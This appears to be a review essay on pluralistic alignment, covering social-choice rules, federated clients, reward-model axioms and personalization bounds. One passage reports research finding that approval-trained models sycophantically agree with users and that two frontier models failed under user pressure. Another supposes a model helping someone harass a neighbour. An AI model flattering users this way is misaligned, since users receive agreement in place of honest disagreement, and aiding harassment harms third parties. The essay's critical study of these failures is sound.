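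These figures measure agreement with chatbots, not variation in values. But Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, compared values directly in three large surveys and found more consensus than disagreement between countries. This may be why Srewa and colleagues' country clients were so easy to reconcile. Other researchers defend the country as a unit, and Wightman and colleagues' data give them some support. Differences between countries barely shrank after each sample was reweighted to have the same mix of ages, incomes, religions and other characteristics.

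People who share an outlook across borders lose the most. In the European data, Muslims matched the models worst of all the demographic groups. A religious minority that makes up 5% of each of 20 equally large countries has as many members as one whole country, but it is outnumbered 19 to 1 in every client. A maximin objective can't protect it, because no client represents it.

In its tests, *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) records a country's full distribution of answers, which preserves the size of each minority. Ramesh and colleagues kept only the most popular answer, which removes minority views before training begins. Even the full distribution doesn't show who holds which view, so a model can't use it to serve a particular person.

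### Where client accuracy stops being a guide

In most federated experiments, a client's loss compares the model's output with a correct label in the client's own data. The loss doesn't depend on what other clients receive, honest clients have no reason to change their labels, and the labels stay the same as the client uses the model. Each of these conditions can fail when the labels reflect values, as five kinds of request illustrate.

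| Request | Does the reply affect only the user? | Is the user's approval a good test? | Reason to misreport | Can use change the user's view? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A blunt or gentle tone | Almost always | Yes | Little | Yes, at little cost |
| A recipe for a religious diet | Usually | Yes | Little | Rarely |
| Medical advice | Not with infectious diseases | For goals, but not for facts | Little | Yes |
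| A contested historical claim | No | Only in part | Strong | Yes |
| Help with harassing a neighbour | No | No | Strong | Yes |

The federated findings apply almost unchanged to tone. They also apply well to diet, provided the model has the person's own rules and doesn't infer them from a religious label.

When patients compare pieces of medical advice, their choices show which advice sounded convincing. Judging whether the advice is right takes other evidence, such as hospital records of what happened to patients. If a group mistakenly believes that a treatment works, fine-tuning a model on its preferences will raise the group's measured satisfaction but make the advice worse. The group's preferences are a better guide to its goals, such as whether a longer life is worth a painful treatment.

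With the historical claim, people also care what the model tells others. Suppose two groups want A and B in opposite proportions, 80/20 and 20/80, and let w be how much each group cares about the other's replies relative to its own. If each group gets its preferred distribution, its own replies match its wishes and the other group's miss them by 0.6, for a total of 0.6w. If both get an even split, the total is 0.3 + 0.3w. Separate answers are therefore better only when w is below 1, meaning people care more about their own replies than about the other group's. w is close to zero for tone, but it may well exceed 1 for a massacre that one group commemorates and another denies.

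The neighbour in the last example isn't a client, so no measure of client accuracy includes the neighbour's loss. A model that helps with the harassment has a low loss for the user.

### Exaggeration and changing views

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) shows how people can gain by misreporting their preferences. Suppose three people rate a reply from 0 to 10, and their honest ratings are 3, 6 and 6, which average 5. If the first person reports 0 instead, the average falls to 4, closer to their honest rating of 3. The median stays at 6 whatever the first person reports, so they gain nothing by exaggerating if the median is used.

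But the median also ignores how far an honest minority is from everyone else. In Yu and colleagues' Reddit experiment, it left far more users worse off than ordinary averaging did. A rule that limits what people gain by exaggerating can also limit how much those with unusual preferences gain by reporting them honestly. Conitzer and colleagues cite a classic theorem that every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards misreporting. Letting each person choose their own tone removes the incentive to exaggerate, since exaggerating would only give that person the wrong tone.

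Using a model can also change the preferences that a developer is trying to measure. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) warn in *The benefits, risks and bounds of personalizing the alignment of large language models to individuals* that personalized models may amplify a user's existing biases, because they learn from choices that their earlier replies have shaped. The evidence for this comes mainly from social media and recommender systems. If the warning is right, rising satisfaction could mean that the model serves a group better, or that the group has come to expect what the model provides. A developer could separate the two by recording people's views before they start using a personalized model, then comparing how those views change with how views change in a similar group that uses the generic model.

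### Personalization within common bounds

Kirk and colleagues propose three tiers of control. The law forbids some content for everyone, such as incitement to genocide. Each company sets further limits but cannot override the law. Users may adapt the model freely within both sets of limits, for instance by changing its reading level or style.

They argue that personalization lets people with different values use the same technology without having to accept one another's worldviews, while the upper tiers protect third parties. Under this scheme, users decide matters of tone and diet, and the company settles most disputes about medical advice and history. The law already covers serious harassment.

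The obvious worry is that majorities and companies set the bounds on personalization. Kirk and colleagues accept that one company might allow far-left or far-right personas while another allows only centrist ones. A minority whose views fall outside the permitted range can still choose a reading level but can't get the answers it cares about.

*Position* (2026), which urges developers to align AI with human aspirations rather than human flaws, argues that a non-negotiable floor should come first, even though it excludes a vast number of preferences that people really hold. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) is more conciliatory. It argues that some decisions, such as a shared safety policy, can't preserve every disagreement indefinitely, so their legitimacy has to come from a fair procedure.

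A developer could also restrict what the bounds may cover. Kirk and colleagues mention the philosopher John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which allows limits on a person's freedom only to prevent harm to others. Under that principle, a majority couldn't forbid replies that follow a diet it finds strange. The principle is less helpful in the historical case because each side may regard the other's account as harmful.

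### Explicit collective choice

If groups must share an answer, someone has to decide how to combine their preferences. Conitzer and colleagues object that RLHF does this only implicitly, and they suggest adding an explicit vote:

1. A jury of several people ranks the possible answers to the same prompt.
2. A published voting rule combines their rankings into one.
3. The reward model learns from the combined ranking.

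In another version, a model predicts how people with given characteristics would rate each answer. The developer then combines the predicted ratings for a representative sample of the population, so a group's influence no longer depends on how many comparisons it supplied. But the annotation studies found that such characteristics explain little about individuals.

Making the rule explicit also exposes how much depends on it. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 23 people rank three answers:

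| Number of people | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Borda counting, which ordinary reward models follow implicitly, puts C first. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. In head-to-head votes, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The ranked pairs method drops the narrowest of these results, A's win over B, which puts B first. Each answer wins under one of the three rules, so whoever chooses the rule may be able to decide which answer wins.

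Conitzer and colleagues reply that developers can choose a rule for its general properties, before anyone knows which answers it will favour. One is that adding a near-copy of an answer shouldn't change which of the other answers wins. Suppose 52% of diners prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one, and someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options. If the diners who prefer it split evenly, each floor gets 26% of first choices and the Indian restaurant wins with 48%. This property matters here because a chatbot often produces several nearly identical replies. Borda counting badly violates it.

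The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) similarly describes alignment as a search for fair principles for including the values people hold. A voting rule with good properties can still give a minority nothing. If a jury reflects the population and decides by majority vote, a group with 10% of the members can lose every vote.

### Axioms for a reward model

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) starts from conditions that any acceptable method should meet. Pareto optimality requires the method to rank one answer above another if everybody prefers it. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority's choices between pairs form a consistent ranking, the method adopts that ranking. The paper proves that Bradley-Terry reward learning and broad generalizations of it fail basic conditions of this kind when scores are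 weighted sums of an answer's features.

A small example shows how a reward model can contradict a unanimous preference. Suppose 80% of people like formal answers, 20% dislike them, and everyone likes accuracy. The weights on formality and accuracy are (2, 1) for the larger group and (−2, 1) for the smaller. People always choose the answer they score higher, and the data contain equal numbers of three comparisons:

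| How the first answer differs from the second | Share preferring the first |
|---|---|
| Formality +1, accuracy −1 | 80% |
| Formality +2, accuracy +1 | 80% |
| Formality the same, accuracy +0.1 | 100% |

The first two comparisons have the same 80/20 split, so training pushes the reward model towards the same score lead in both, although the answers in the second differ twice as much in formality. With weights a for formality and b for accuracy, equal leads require a − b = 2a + b, which makes b negative whenever a is positive. The third comparison pushes b up, but not enough to make it positive. The fitted weights are about 0.89 for formality and −0.29 for accuracy, so the model ranks the less accurate answer higher in the third comparison, although everyone prefers the more accurate one.

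The problem isn't confined to toy cases, even though real reward models are neural networks, which learn their own features and can avoid this particular mistake. The reward models in MaxMin-RLHF's theorem and SharedRep-RLHF are linear in their final features. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) recounts that Ge and colleagues adapted a voting rule that meets both conditions. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers an algorithm that violates them less often than Bradley-Terry on simulated and real preferences. The paper leaves open how to extend the method to non-linear models and how to run it efficiently on many answers.

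Pareto optimality and majority consistency give minorities little protection. The first applies only when nobody disagrees, and the second requires a method to side with 51% against 49% on every pair of options.

### Proportional representation

Proportional representation gives groups influence according to their size. *Proportional Representation in Artificial Intelligence* (Fazli and Alipour, 2026) describes the usual standard. When n voters choose k representatives, a united group of at least n/k people deserves one representative, and a group twice as large deserves two. If 1,000 users share five models, a group of 200 with the same preferences can claim one model and a group of 400 can claim two, but a group of 150 isn't guaranteed any.

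The same idea applies to the collection of reward functions that Shapira and colleagues fit to the split among annotators. They prove that a small collection can nearly match that split, and their method avoids the problem of labels.

A threshold of n/k, where n is the number of users and k the number of models, still excludes small groups. Guaranteeing a model to any united 2% of users takes 50 models, and a developer would have to check each one separately. A minority can also have a fair share of the reward functions without getting a fair share of good answers. If the system picks a function at random for each reply, a member of a 20% minority gets the minority's answer one time in five.

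Shapira and colleagues suggest showing several replies when people disagree, so users can choose. They also prove that a developer can remove extreme functions from the collection and still stay close to the observed split. This guards against fanatics, but a function that represents a very small group with unusual values might look just as extreme.

When a decision can have only one outcome, proportionality can only apply across many decisions. Fazli and Alipour give the example of participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend public money and a united group controls a share of the funds in proportion to its size. Under the same idea, a united fifth of users would decide two of ten disputed rules for moderating comments. That would be fair to the group, but those two rules would also apply to all other users.

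### Which form of pluralism?

Some of these disputes come from looking for one form of pluralism that fits every use. Steerable pluralism suits tone and diet, because the user can state a preference and nobody else has to share it. The usual objection is that broad labels invite stereotypes, and the evidence supports this. Asking users about the particular choice, such as whether they eat pork, avoids most of the problem.

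Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating a population but poorly suited to advising a person. If 10% of people believe a false medical claim, a model whose answers match the population's views would repeat the claim to one patient in ten.

For political questions, *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) recommends Overton pluralism and gives the example of an application that helps voters compare parties. It proposes that democratic institutions, trusted third parties or a consortium of political parties decide which answers count as reasonable. This takes the decision away from the developer, but established parties could use the arrangement to exclude a new rival.

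A model can also meet any of these standards on average and still fail in individual conversations. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that training on human approval encourages models to agree with whoever is asking. A model might express every view across the population while each user hears only their own. The paper therefore recommends that developers test whether a model brings up disagreement within a single conversation, and it reports shortcomings in two frontier models when users pressured them.

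### Division and majority rule

Critics of separate models fear the same problem on a larger scale. Kirk and colleagues list polarization as a risk of personalization, with groups retreating into echo chambers. Conitzer and colleagues compare separate models to a dinner party that splits up because its members can't agree on a restaurant. Splitting up can be better than forcing a minority to eat somewhere it dislikes, but it may divide people unnecessarily, and AI systems that act for different groups may come into conflict. Some institutions can't split at all. A national government that adopted two systems for its citizens would in effect divide the country.

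This is only a forecast so far, because none of the personalization experiments described here measured whether people with different models grew further apart. The risk also depends on how the models differ. If they present the same facts in different tones, their users still have those facts in common, which may not be true if the models give different accounts of a war.

A common model can cause division too. Conitzer and colleagues note that people who believe a system serves them badly may pool their resources and build their own. A majority that sets the common bounds to suit itself therefore gives minorities a reason to leave, which supporters of a common model want to avoid. But only groups with enough money, expertise and data can build their own model. A small group may stay because it has no alternative, so staying doesn't show that it accepts the bounds.
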